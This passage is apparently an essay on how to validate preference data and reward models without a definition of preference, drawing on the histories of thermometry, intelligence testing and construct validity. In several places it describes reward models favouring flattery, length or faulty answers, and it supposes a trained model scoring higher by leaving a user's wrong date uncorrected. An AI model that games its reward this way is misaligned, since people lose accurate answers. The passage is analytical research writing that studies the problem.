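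Economists have something closer to laws. For decades they have asked people in surveys what they would pay for things nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers. They have no market price to check the answers against, but they have a theory of how the answers should change. Support for a policy should fall as its cost rises. A larger improvement should be worth at least as much as a smaller one it includes, and willingness to pay should rise with income.

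Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied these tests to six language models. They gave each model a published survey about water quality and told it to advise a household on how to vote. In the first round, with a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, even when the policy cost $3,000 a year, so the researchers could not infer from its votes how much it valued clean water. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every theoretical test the researchers could score. Yet at the same income, their valuations averaged about four and six times those of the people in the original survey. Passing showed that the models' answers were coherent, but not that they were right. As Alexander and Kling point out, a model could also pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance.

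AI responses usually have no price, but a comparable law may apply to them. If two responses are identical except that one contains an error, people who know about the error and have to rely on the answer should choose the other. People can accept this law whether they define preference as choice or as informed desire. A reward model that often scores the faulty response higher therefore fails under both definitions, so researchers can identify the failure without deciding which definition is correct.

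### Links as inequalities

Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Construct Validity*, a lecture for the National Bureau of Economic Research, turn a network into inequalities that a computer can check. They start with a menu of candidate measures. For each measure *m*, the network implies conditions such as these:

- correlation of *m* with a related quantity ≥ *c*
- size of the correlation of *m* with a distinct quantity ≤ *d*
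- (average of *m* in group 1 − average of *m* in group 0) / standard deviation of *m* ≥ *δ*

The third condition applies to groups that should differ on the construct. For example, patients with an anxiety state should score differently from other people on an anxiety test. Researchers choose the thresholds *c*, *d* and *δ* from theory, earlier evidence or expert opinion. The measures that meet every condition form the *admissible set*.

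Suppose a developer can score responses by contractors' quick choices, by the choices of contractors who have checked the facts, or by an AI judge's verdicts. The developer wants scores that go with later use of the answer, don't go with flattery, and separate correct answers from copies with an error put in. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Measure | Correlation with later use (at least .30) | Correlation with flattery (at most .20) | Gap between correct and faulty, in standard deviations (at least .50) | Admissible? |
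|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick choices | .35 | .40 | .20 | No |
| Informed choices | .40 | .10 | .90 | Yes |
| AI judge | .32 | .15 | .80 | Yes |

Two measures pass, and the network gives no reason to choose between them. If a new model beats the old one by 0.1 standard deviations on informed choices and by 0.4 on the AI judge's verdicts, the developer can say only that the improvement is between 0.1 and 0.4. That would often be enough to compare two models. It is less helpful for training, because the algorithm needs one score to maximise, and two measures that both pass on today's responses might lead to very different new responses.

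The thresholds also matter. In the water survey, the newest models' valuations passed a test that checked only whether they rose with income, as theory requires, even though they rose faster than people's usually do. Dell and Rambachan recommend reporting by how much each measure passes or fails each condition. The quantities used for checking, such as the flattery ratings in my example, need validating too, but this chain of validation has to end somewhere. Dell and Rambachan prefer a few links to well-measured quantities over a dense network of poorly justified links. They also warn that a measure that is valid as a description may stop being valid once decisions depend on it.

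### Few constructs have had a network

Psychologists made the 1955 paper famous, but few did what it recommended. Schimmack complains that researchers rarely use networks to estimate how valid a measure is, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Researchers often offer only reliability as evidence. The few studies that compare several methods suggest that about 30% to 50% of the variation in rating scales is valid, and Schimmack doubts that a measure below 30% has much practical use. We have no reason to assume that contractors' ratings of AI responses do better.

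Cronbach had second thoughts as well. Shepard (1993), in *Evaluating Test Validity*, quotes him complaining in 1989 that test manuals "rake together miscellaneous correlations" and that rival explanations are seldom investigated. Cronbach also admitted that it had been "pretentious to dress up our immature science in positivist language". The positivist philosophers behind the original proposal took physics as their model, and Shepard thinks social scientists can no longer assume that human behaviour follows laws like those of physics.

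Other critics think the idea itself is wrong. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, discusses the psychologist Denny Borsboom's objection that few, if any, psychological terms have a network that identifies them unambiguously. Borsboom holds that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. A network could give "preference" a clear meaning even if raters had no preferences. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) distinguishes the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* dismisses as outdated the view that theories are nomological networks, and recommends judging theories partly by how well they explain the evidence.

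The usual defence is that people can make predictions from even a sketchy network. Cronbach and Meehl's example is the "psychopathic deviate" scale in the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Psychologists built the scale from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and nurses whose supervisors thought them unafraid of mental patients. A short definition covering all these people would be hard to write, but Cronbach and Meehl say that any clinician who knows the questionnaire would readily guess the results. They call the network behind these guesses "admittedly sketchy (but far from vacuous)". Guesses are better evidence when people make them before seeing the data. For the hunters, Cronbach and Meehl report that experts asked to predict the result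 always named this scale, one other scale, or both.

Shepard thinks researchers can drop the positivism and keep the practice of stating hypotheses and looking for evidence against them. Schimmack believes psychologists already have good enough theories of attitudes, personality and well-being to begin. Freiesleben suggests that networks in psychology stayed thin partly because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas researchers can easily give one language model many tests. This is a good reply for tests of what AI systems can do, but it helps less with preference data, because the preferences belong to people.

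Researchers are still trying to build nomological networks. In *ALIGNS*, Larsen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model-based system on validated questionnaires to map how constructs and measures relate. In one evaluation, widely used questionnaires for anxiety and depression converged on a single dimension of emotional distress. Psychologists may still have to revise what they mean by anxiety, seventy years after Cronbach and Meehl used it as their example.

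The history of anxiety tests gives little support for line 4, the claim that alignment must wait for a definition. But Cronbach and Meehl wrote that until a test has been validated, its user has "no justification for employing the test as a basis for terminal decisions" and should treat its results as suggestions for other evidence to confirm. Training a model on reward scores and releasing it without further checks would break this rule. OpenAI's researchers came closer to following it with InstructGPT when they also measured how often the model made up facts.

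## Temperature and intelligence as quantities measured before they were defined

People had been building thermometers for about 250 years when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed in 1848 a definition of temperature that did not depend on how any particular substance behaves. Their work had produced instruments that needed little correction under Kelvin's eventual definition, which counts against the claim in line 2 that nobody can validate a measure of something undefined. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang reconstructed how this happened in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Psychologists give a similar account of intelligence tests, though the outcome is less settled, and preference data are more like the tests than like thermometers.

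### From felt warmth to fixed points

People first judged temperature by touch. Anyone can tell that tea is hotter than bathwater, but not by how much, and touch can be misleading. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a lukewarm basin, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A *thermoscope*, a tube in which a fluid rises as it warms, has no numbers on it, but it shows that the basin is equally warm throughout. People originally trusted thermoscopes because the fluid usually rose when things felt warmer. Chang thinks that to replace an old standard, a new one generally has to agree with it in most cases, and people can then use the new standard to overrule the old one in the rest.

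Putting numbers on the tube requires *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, lists some early candidates: a candle flame, the greatest heat of summer, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water that a motionless hand could endure. Nobody could check these with a thermometer, because making one required fixed points. But a thermoscope could rule out a bad candidate, since its fluid would stop at different heights on different occasions.

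The boiling point of water also turned out to vary, though it had looked like a safer fixed point. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100.0°C in a metal one. The English scientist Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead. This worked, but only because ordinary air contains dust for steam to condense on. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo recounts Chang's conclusion that fixed points "must be manufactured" if nature doesn't supply good ones.

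### Checking a thermometer without a thermometer

Two fixed points settle only two readings. Chang compares three thermometers, filled with different liquids, that agree in freezing water and in boiling water but nowhere between:

| Liquid | Freezing water (°C) | First bath between | Second bath | Third bath | Boiling water (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Alcohol | 0 | 22 | 44 | 70 | 100 |
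| Water | 0 | 5 | 26 | 57 | 100 |

Chang calls the difficulty of choosing between them the *problem of nomic measurement*, "nomic" meaning "to do with laws". We want to know a quantity X, temperature, that we can't observe directly. To infer it from a quantity Y that we can observe, the height of a liquid, we need the law that connects them, X = f(Y). But to discover that law by experiment, we would have to compare values of Y with values of X, and we have no values of X until we have a thermometer we can trust. Reward models have the same problem. X is what people want, Y is what they choose, and the Bradley–Terry formula is the assumed law.

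De Luc tried to get round this problem by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. The mixture should be exactly halfway between the two, which is 40 on De Luc's scale, where water boils at 80. According to the NYU notes, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But the calculation assumes that each degree takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton argued that the mixture must be hotter than De Luc thought, and René-Just Haüy argued that it must be cooler. Both relied on theories, since abandoned, that treated heat as a material substance. They couldn't settle the matter by experiment, because that required a thermometer already known to be accurate.

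In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault used a less demanding test. A real physical property can have only one value in a given situation, so thermometers of the same type should at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354.0°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Regnault then filled air thermometers with air at different densities, and their readings stayed within about 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C. He still used a mercury thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes in his apparatus, but the tubes held so little air that this did little harm.

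Regnault's test required almost no theory of heat, and mercury thermometers failed it. But passing it did not prove that air thermometers were right. Bathroom scales that all read 2 kg too high would pass the same test. Two types of thermometer might also each pass and still disagree with each other, and the test could not then decide between them.

### A definition after the fact

Kelvin's definition relied on an imaginary engine described by Sadi Carnot, which runs without friction, takes in heat from a hot body and releases heat into a cold one. In 1848 Kelvin proposed to choose the degrees so that a unit of heat dropping by one degree would always produce the same amount of work. On this scale, the air thermometer's 200°C came out at about 180. James Joule then convinced Kelvin that an engine uses up some of the heat in doing work, and by 1854 Kelvin had a different definition:

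T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Here Q₁ is the heat the engine takes in from the hot body at temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it releases to the cold body at T₂. If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and releases 300, T₁ is four-thirds of T₂, for example 400 and 300 kelvins (127°C and 27°C).

Nobody can build such an engine, but a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give the same temperatures. Joule and Kelvin worked out how far real gases fall short of the ideal by forcing them through a narrow opening and measuring how much they cooled. The air thermometer, which Regnault had chosen before anyone had defined temperature, was wrong by only 0.18 degrees at 200°C and 0.41 degrees at 300°C, according to the NYU notes.

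The corrections were themselves circular, since physicists calculated them from readings on uncorrected thermometers. To get around this, we assume that the air thermometer is right, calculate the correction, adjust the thermometer, and recalculate the correction from the adjusted readings. If the corrections shrink with each repetition, and thermometers with different gases end up at the same values, it no longer matters that the first assumption was wrong. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* says that nobody can answer "What is temperature?" and "What counts as measuring it?" separately, so scientists improved their answers to both together.

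A defender of line 2 can say that nobody had shown the air thermometer to be valid until there was a definition to judge it by. This objection has some merit, because Regnault had shown only that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals. But it doesn't justify line 4, that developers should find the definition before relying on the measure. If physicists had followed that advice, Joule and Kelvin would have had no thermometers to use in their experiments.

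### Binet's test and the teachers

Cronbach and Meehl tell a short version of this story to defend psychological tests. People began with a vague idea of hotness. They found that a column of mercury expanded when things felt hotter, that observers agreed on the readings, and that thermometers made other regularities more precise. For example, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Finally, the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, explained why mercury expands. The sense of touch, the original criterion, became a minor and unreliable source of evidence. Cronbach and Meehl describe this as lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, but "in a legitimate and fruitful way."

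They thought the same had happened with intelligence. *Introduction to "New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals"* (Minton, 1998) explains that Francis Galton had tried to measure it in the late nineteenth century by the sharpness of people's senses. Binet had a more practical aim in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905). He wanted to identify children whose intelligence lagged behind their age so that schools could place them in special classes. His tests began by checking whether a child's eyes followed a lighted match and whether the child could tell a piece of chocolate from a block of wood.

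Binet had no agreed definition of intelligence. He called the word vague and comprehensive, and thought intelligence was mainly judgement, or good sense. He dropped many tests after trying them in schools, and compared psychologists who devised theirs from theory to a man colonising Algeria on a map in his dressing gown. He also denied that his scale was strictly a measure, because minds can't be laid side by side like lengths. The scale ranked children, as a thermoscope ranks temperatures, and that was enough for his purpose.

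According to Cronbach and Meehl, people first valued the intelligence test because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements, and would otherwise have thrown it out. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists would trust the score and look for what had misled the teachers or held the child back.

The comparison with temperature gets weaker here. Test scores were more consistent than teachers' opinions, but psychologists had no counterpart of the kinetic theory to explain why doing well on Binet's questions should indicate intelligence. So they could not rule out that the three teachers had noticed something the test missed.

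### Spearman's general ability

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Charles Spearman (1904) found earlier researchers' results in disarray. One study of about 1,200 children linked teachers' estimates of their ability most clearly to quick reactions. In another, the children whom teachers called bright were more prone to an illusion in which the larger of two equal weights feels lighter. Spearman proposed to use correlations to determine which abilities belonged together, instead of starting from lists of mental faculties.

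Children who were good at telling musical pitches apart also tended to be good at telling shades and weights apart, and Spearman inferred that a single general ability explained all three. Zhao, in *Measuring the non-existent*, calls this an inference to the best explanation, in which the ability must exist because the pattern would otherwise be a mystery.

The pattern was quite specific. Suppose four tests correlate .9, .8, .7 and .6 with general ability, and have nothing else in common. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their correlations with the ability:

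- tests 1 and 2: .9 × .8 = .72
- tests 3 and 4: .7 × .6 = .42
- tests 1 and 3: .9 × .7 = .63
- tests 2 and 4: .8 × .6 = .48

The products .72 × .42 and .63 × .48 must therefore be equal, and both come to about .30. We have no reason to expect this of four arbitrary tests, so it looks like good evidence of a single cause.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that it isn't. Suppose instead that the mind has many small, unrelated abilities, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests will correlate because their selections overlap, and the expected correlation is the square root of the product of the shares of abilities they draw on. If the four tests draw on 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the abilities, the correlations are again .72, .42, .63 and .48. A person's score would then reflect how many of the small abilities they have, and there would be no general ability for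 it to measure.

Both accounts fit the correlations, and both explain why scores predict things like school marks. The ratings in the Suez Canal example could similarly reflect a taste for confident prose or a taste for correct dates. Boring's definition of intelligence as "what the tests test" let psychologists carry on without choosing between the accounts. Eronen describes a continuing dispute in which critics such as Joel Michell and Günter Trendler argue that psychologists have no reason to believe they are measuring anything. According to Eronen, this criticism has had few if any practical effects on psychological testing. In reply to the critics, Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh point out that statistical models of test answers make predictions that could fail, so checking those predictions indirectly tests the assumption that there is a measurable quantity.

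### What the thermometer makers could count on

Early thermometer makers had no definition of temperature, but they had exact laws. A hot body always cools when it touches a cold one, and the cold one warms. Intelligence testers have only correlations. For preference, the nearest thing to a law is still that people avoid known errors in answers they have to rely on. This might even serve as a fixed point, but developers would have to set it up as carefully as physicists did the steam point, by making sure that raters know about the errors and have a reason to care. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, thinks that such regularities are intrinsically hard for psychologists to find. Fechner could tie a sensation to a light or sound that everyone in the room could observe, but much of psychology depends on people's reports about things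 in themselves that nobody else can inspect.

Scientists also had instruments that worked in different ways and still agreed. In 1837 Claude Pouillet used a thermocouple, which measures temperature by an electric current between two metals, to measure the freezing point of mercury as −40.5°C. Six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. Comparing instruments could also expose a bad one. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank, and put the melting point of copper at 4,587°F, when it is about 1,984°F. The NYU notes quote Chang's view that each rival method was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and that the main strength of these methods was that they agreed with one another.

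Measures of preference are less independent of each other than separately calibrated thermometers. A reward model learns from people's choices, so when it agrees with them, it is like a thermometer whose marks were copied from another thermometer. Disagreement is also harder to interpret. If two thermometers in the same bath differ, at least one is wrong, but two raters who choose different answers may both be right about what they want. Regnault's test therefore applies to one person asked the same question twice, but not straightforwardly to a group of people.

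It also helped that measuring a temperature hardly changes it. There were exceptions, such as when De Luc's thermometer carried air back into the water he had purified. But he could see what had gone wrong, and he purged the water again with the thermometer already inside. People may behave differently when they know they are being studied, and Luchetti expects this to matter more for complex abilities that involve language than for simple sensations. Binet warned examiners that a careless word could put a child on the right track. Measurement may affect a rater's preference even more if the rater only forms it when asked.

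Nobody was trying to manipulate the thermometer's reading, but Binet couldn't assume the same of his intelligence test. He warned that parents who wanted free board and lodging for a child in an institution might teach the child to fake a disability. Zhao discusses Shepard's example of the MCAT, the American medical school entrance test. If students replace humanities courses with science courses to improve their scores, the scores may become worse at identifying future doctors. Developers use a reward model in order to train another model to score higher on it, and this training moves toward responses that nobody has compared. Even without that pressure, a measure can fail outside the range where people have checked it. In Siberia in the 1730s and 1740s, Johann Gmelin praised his mercury thermometer for not being deceived as the senses are, but he recorded −120°F on it because the mercury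 had frozen.

Temperature shows that line 2 is false as a general rule, but it gives developers little reason to expect the same success with preference. Intelligence tests are a better guide. A school can use a score to decide who needs extra help without knowing whether Spearman or Godfrey Thomson was right, but teaching a child the answers would raise the score without making the child more intelligent.

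### A thermometer for what people want

In *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?*, alignment researcher John Wentworth considers how to automate interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. One popular idea is to have people examine parts of a network and write explanations, then train another network to produce similar ones. Wentworth compares this to having people stick their fingers in things and report how hot they are, then training a network to imitate the reports. The result would be far less useful than a thermometer, which gives a single number that reliably predicts what will happen when two objects touch. In Wentworth's view, most of the achievement was noticing that such a number existed.

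Wentworth was not writing about reward models, but a reward model is very close to the network trained on fingers.

A commenter called Davidmanheim objected that we can measure weight and temperature because we understand the laws of physical systems, whereas measuring alignment might first require understanding all human values. Wentworth answered that alignment need not be the thing to measure, and that researchers have to discover which quantities are natural to measure. Davidmanheim accepted this, but added that people will go on measuring goals that aren't natural quantities, and that those measures will degrade more when someone optimises for them. Some philosophers of science similarly worry that concepts such as poverty have too many sides to fit on a single scale without losing some of their meaning, and the same may well be true of helpfulness.

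A different commenter defended judging temperature by touch. Asking people is probably the best way to find out how hot something *feels*, and anything that exists only in people's heads has to be measured there. Human reports are noisy, like all instruments, but they can still be reliable enough to predict other things, though never as exactly as a thermometer. The reply was that nobody knows quite what human reports measure. They may combine the best information available to people in familiar situations, but unless we know what goes into them, we can't tell how reliable they will be in new ones, such as when somebody is trying to deceive the person reporting. Training a network to imitate the reports only adds another source of error.

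Both commenters have a point, because a rater who compares two answers does two jobs. The first is to detect qualities such as accuracy, which a rater can misjudge just as a hand can misjudge the temperature of water. A historical record is a better guide than a rater to when the Suez Canal opened, and running code is a better guide to whether it works. The second job is to say which qualities matter and how much. Human reports are much easier to defend here, since no instrument could correct people about what they want in the way that a thermoscope corrects the impression of a cold hand. But a single recorded choice mixes the two judgments, so a reward model trained on such choices learns the rater's mistakes about the canal along with the rater's wish for a correct answer.

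## Convergent and discriminant validity

A test score, like a rater's choice, reflects more than the attribute it is meant to measure. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several attributes, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations. Scores for the same attribute should correlate even when the methods differ (*convergent validity*), and scores for different attributes should correlate much less (*discriminant validity*). This check requires only a claim that two attributes are distinct and two ways of measuring each, whereas Cronbach and Meehl needed a network of laws to determine which correlations to expect.

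### Traits and methods

A score depends partly on the trait, meaning the attribute being measured, and partly on how it was measured. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike pointed to ratings of teachers in which intelligence correlated .63 with quality of voice. That seems too high to reflect the traits alone, so a general impression of each teacher probably influenced both ratings. This *halo effect* is one source of *method variance*, the variation in scores that comes from the way of measuring. But intelligence and voice quality might really be that closely related, and to find out we would have to measure both in some other way as well.

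Campbell and Fiske used the same idea to distinguish reliability from validity. They defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. The 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's contractors is close to a measure of reliability, since they all compared responses under the same instructions.

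To check a set of measures, we put all the correlations in one table and look for four things:

1. Scores for the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero.
2. They should correlate more than scores for different traits by different methods.
3. They should also correlate more than scores for different traits by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to each other in the same pattern whichever method we use.

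Campbell and Fiske found that published measures rarely met all of these requirements, even though they seem minimal. In a 1934 study, children rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. The four ratings correlated between .63 and .78 with one another, but only .10 to .16 with word-association tests of the same traits. The same pattern appeared in rats. Hunger and thirst correlated .87 when an experimenter measured both with an activity wheel, while hunger on the wheel correlated only .48 with hunger in a different apparatus.

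The best data they could find were ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists by themselves, their teammates and the staff. Only 13 of the 22 traits had clearly significant validity in every comparison. Assertiveness was among the best, with a correlation of .46 between self-ratings and teammates' ratings. Yet self-ratings of assertiveness correlated slightly more, at .48, with teammates' ratings of talkativeness.

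### Correctness and agreement with the user

Suppose a developer has human raters, a reward model and an AI judge each score several hundred responses for correctness and for agreement with the user, meaning how much a response endorses what the user already thinks. The correlations below are invented, and those for the same trait are in bold.

| | Human: correctness | Human: agreement | Reward model: correctness | Reward model: agreement | AI judge: correctness |
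|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: agreement | .60 | | | | |
| Reward model: correctness | **.45** | .40 | | | |
| Reward model: agreement | .40 | **.45** | .60 | | |
| AI judge: correctness | **.45** | .40 | **.45** | .40 | |
| AI judge: agreement | .40 | **.45** | .40 | **.45** | .60 |

The three methods seem to support each other, since their correctness scores correlate .45, about as well as the trainees and their teammates agreed on assertiveness. But the measure fails the requirement that a trait should matter more than the method. The reward model's correctness score correlates .60 with its score for agreement with the user, so the correctness score predicts the agreement score better than it predicts human raters' correctness scores.

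We can estimate how poorly the scores distinguish correctness from agreement if we assume that each score is a sum of independent parts. All six scores share 40% of their variation. Scores for the same trait share another 5% (.45 − .40), and scores from the same method share another 20% (.60 − .40). The remaining 35% is noise or is specific to one score. So only 5% of the variation distinguishes the two traits, a quarter as much as comes from the method.

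The common 40% is harder to interpret. Campbell and Fiske discuss a similar result from tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, some in words and some in pictures. In one estimate, a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variation, the form of the questions for just over 21% and their subject for just over 11%. The general factor might be real competence or skill at multiple-choice tests, since both forms were multiple choice. In the invented table, the common 40% may arise because users are often right, so correct responses tend to agree with them, or because all three methods favour fluent prose.

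In either case, training on the "correctness" score would be risky. If a user writes that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 and asks for a paragraph about it, a model might score higher by not correcting the date to 1869.

The developer could find this out without a definition of correctness, so line 2 doesn't prevent anyone from showing that a measure is invalid. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it because, as Campbell and Fiske point out, researchers can show that a trait differs from the others they tested, but not from *all* others. A score that separates correctness from agreement might still fail to separate correctness from length.

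A high correlation between traits within one method doesn't prove a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined AI judges that scored essays on several traits. Their raw scores for different traits correlated between .48 and .79, but good essays tend to be good in several ways. After a statistical adjustment for this, the average correlation was .26. The adjusted correlations for human raters depended heavily on the calculation. They ranged from .00 to .26 when the researchers analysed the human raters alone, and from .36 to .59 when the researchers analysed the same raters together with the AI judges.

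An experiment can settle more than a table of correlations because the researcher can change one attribute while holding the others constant. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, made small edits to texts and gave them to seven AI judges. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed something that should affect the verdict, and human annotators decided which way the verdict should move. With the judges set to be equally steady, they scored .945 for ignoring changes of style but only .319 for responding to changes of substance. They usually responded when a claim became broader but mostly did not when it became more definite. The change in definiteness is close to the difference between "the canal opened in 1859" and "it may have opened in 1869".

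### Reliable answers to meaningless questions

Many psychologists validate a questionnaire without a full matrix. They check that answers to its items correlate, that one or a few factors can account for those correlations, and that the total score correlates with something else. In 2017 Andrew Maul applied these checks to questionnaires designed to measure nothing. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) describes his results and tries to explain them.

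Maul took an existing questionnaire about whether people can change how intelligent they are and replaced "intelligence" with the nonsense word "gavagai". One item became "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". The 400 participants gave remarkably orderly answers. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to different items are related, was .91, and researchers often accept .70. Two related factors accounted for 99% of the variation the items had in common. Total scores correlated .41 with the original questionnaire. They also had small but statistically significant correlations of .09 with both agreeableness and openness.

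People might have guessed a meaning from the rest of the sentence, so Maul removed that too. In a second study, the items were the scrambled Latin that designers use as filler text. In a third, they were blank, with only a number beside each answer scale. Alpha was .96 in both studies, and a single factor accounted for 92% and 98% of the common variation, respectively. Maul concluded that researchers should expect such results from almost any survey and shouldn't treat them as evidence of validity.

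The published replies mostly accepted the warning but disputed what the experiments had shown. Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, doubted that the questionnaires measured nothing. A respondent could decide that "gavagai" meant a personality trait and answer every item about that trait. Each respondent would then give similar answers to near-identical questions, even if no two respondents had the same trait in mind. Rhemtulla and colleagues would have been more worried if items picked at random from different questionnaires had produced equally good results, which they thought unlikely. They also pointed out that the standard statistics assume the researcher has already written sensible items and can't test whether this is true.

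In *Can formal methods provide (necessary and) sufficient conditions for measurement?*, Mari (2017) blamed the instructions, which told people to go with their gut feelings and that no answer was wrong. Mari wondered what would have happened if people had been told to think twice and allowed to answer "don't know". People had nothing to understand, so they repeated themselves, and the statistical analysis made their consistency look like meaning. *Likert or Not, Survey (In)validation Requires Explicit Theories and True Grit* (2017) likewise disagreed somewhat with the demonstration but strongly agreed with its message. In *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined?*, Torres Irribarra agreed that psychologists should define their attributes more carefully, but objected that Maul had left out what people intend to use a questionnaire for.

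Arias et al. then asked 610 people whether they had given "gavagai" a meaning, and 81.3% had. Among those who took it to mean intelligence, alpha was .97 and the scores correlated .94 with the real intelligence questionnaire. Among those who gave it no meaning, alpha was only .55 and the correlation .21. This supports Rhemtulla and colleagues' explanation of the first study. The statistics still can't be trusted, though, because in a second experiment with invented adjectives such as "cethonit", alpha was .89 and a single factor fitted almost perfectly. A closer analysis found three groups: people who chose the middle of the scale, people who disagreed with everything and people who answered more or less at random.

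A rater asked which response is "better" can answer consistently by applying a private meaning of the word, or by always choosing the longer response to finish sooner. Agreement *between* raters is better evidence than anything Maul's questionnaires produced, because private meanings would seldom coincide, but a shared taste could still explain the agreement.

### When two measures disagree

Campbell and Fiske expected that many tables would show no convergence at all, and gave three possible explanations: neither method measures the trait, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing, so each method picks up a different tendency. Similarly, the philosopher Eran Tal argues that when any two measures disagree, we may not be able to tell from the data whether one is wrong or they measure different things. If two thermometers in the same bath disagree, we conclude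 that one is faulty only because we already assume that both measure temperature.

The gap between what people prefer and what people write is a good example. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, point out that "aligned with humans" could mean producing the answers people choose or the answers people would give. They trained three models on human writing from different sources and used them to score how human a response looked. In almost every test pair, the human's answer scored higher than the language model's, so the scores did measure something. But they poorly predicted which of two responses people had preferred in three well-known datasets. When the researchers compared only responses of similar length, agreement with people's preferences fell to chance or below.

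They also show that training on preferences pulls the two apart. If a model already writes exactly as people do, the ideal result of preference training is

new share of a response ∝ human share × e^(reward / β)

where β sets how strongly the training penalises drift from the starting model. Suppose that 70% of people answer a question briefly and 30% at length, that the long answer's reward is one point higher, and that β is 1. The long answer's weight becomes .30 × 2.718 = .82 and the short one's stays at .70, so the trained model answers at length 54% of the time. The mismatch disappears only if every answer people give has the same reward.

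When people had written all the responses, models trained towards the preferred ones were worse at predicting new human answers than models trained on all the responses equally. Training towards the less preferred responses had the same effect, and so did shuffling the weights at random, in all 40 attempts. Any uneven weighting causes this effect, so it is not evidence that people dislike human writing.

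The data aren't the only reason to say that the measures are of different things. Someone who would write two quick lines to a stranger may still want a patient, thorough reply from an assistant, so preference data aren't at fault for failing to predict what people write. But developers also use these models to stand in for people in surveys and experiments, and preference is the wrong target for that purpose.

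### One reward model, nineteen labels

ArmoRM is a reward model that gives each response 19 labelled scores, such as helpfulness, safety and honesty, and combines them into one. An informal 2026 audit of 1,600 responses checked whether the labels were accurate. The helpfulness score correlated .94 with correctness, and safety correlated .86 with honesty. Each pair compares different traits measured by the same method, and the traits are about as hard to tell apart as the rats' hunger and thirst.

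The audit also tested whether each score predicted people's choices, and the result depended on the dataset. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons, only 1 of the 19 scores, readability, passed. The helpfulness score favoured the preferred response just 43% of the time. But 17 scores passed on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and 18 passed on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate separate qualities. The audit counted only readability as a failure there, although at least four of the 18 passing scores fell below its own pass mark of 65%.

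One explanation is that responses in Anthropic's data differ in many ways at once, and that some raters were judging helpfulness and others harmlessness. With pairs that differed mainly in wordiness, the verbosity score's accuracy rose from 39% to 95%. But even on pairs chosen to differ in helpfulness, the safety score picked the more helpful response more often (71%) than the helpfulness score did (67%). A developer who increased the weight on "safety" might get more helpfulness than safety, and couldn't tell this from the label.

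Developers care more about what happens when they train on a reward model than about its labels. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2025), Frick and colleagues trained copies of a language model with different reward models and had people vote on the results. They then looked for tests that take less work and would have predicted the votes. Among tests based on human preferences, the best was how often a reward model picked the preferred response in a pair. How well it reproduced people's ranking of whole AI models barely predicted the votes. This is useful evidence of convergence, but the test and the outcome both measured people's choices between responses. If voters and raters both tend to prefer confident errors, a reward model with the same tendency will do well on both the test and the vote.

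### Length

The best-documented failure of discriminant validity in reward models is that they give higher scores to longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites reports of this from 2020 to 2026. The latest figures, from *One Bias After Another* (2026), are rank correlations between length and reward of .37 and .27 in two current reward models, so length accounts for about 14% and 7% of the variation in rank. This is a small effect when a reward model is used to compare existing responses, but it matters more in training, because a model can make its responses longer more easily than it can add knowledge to them.

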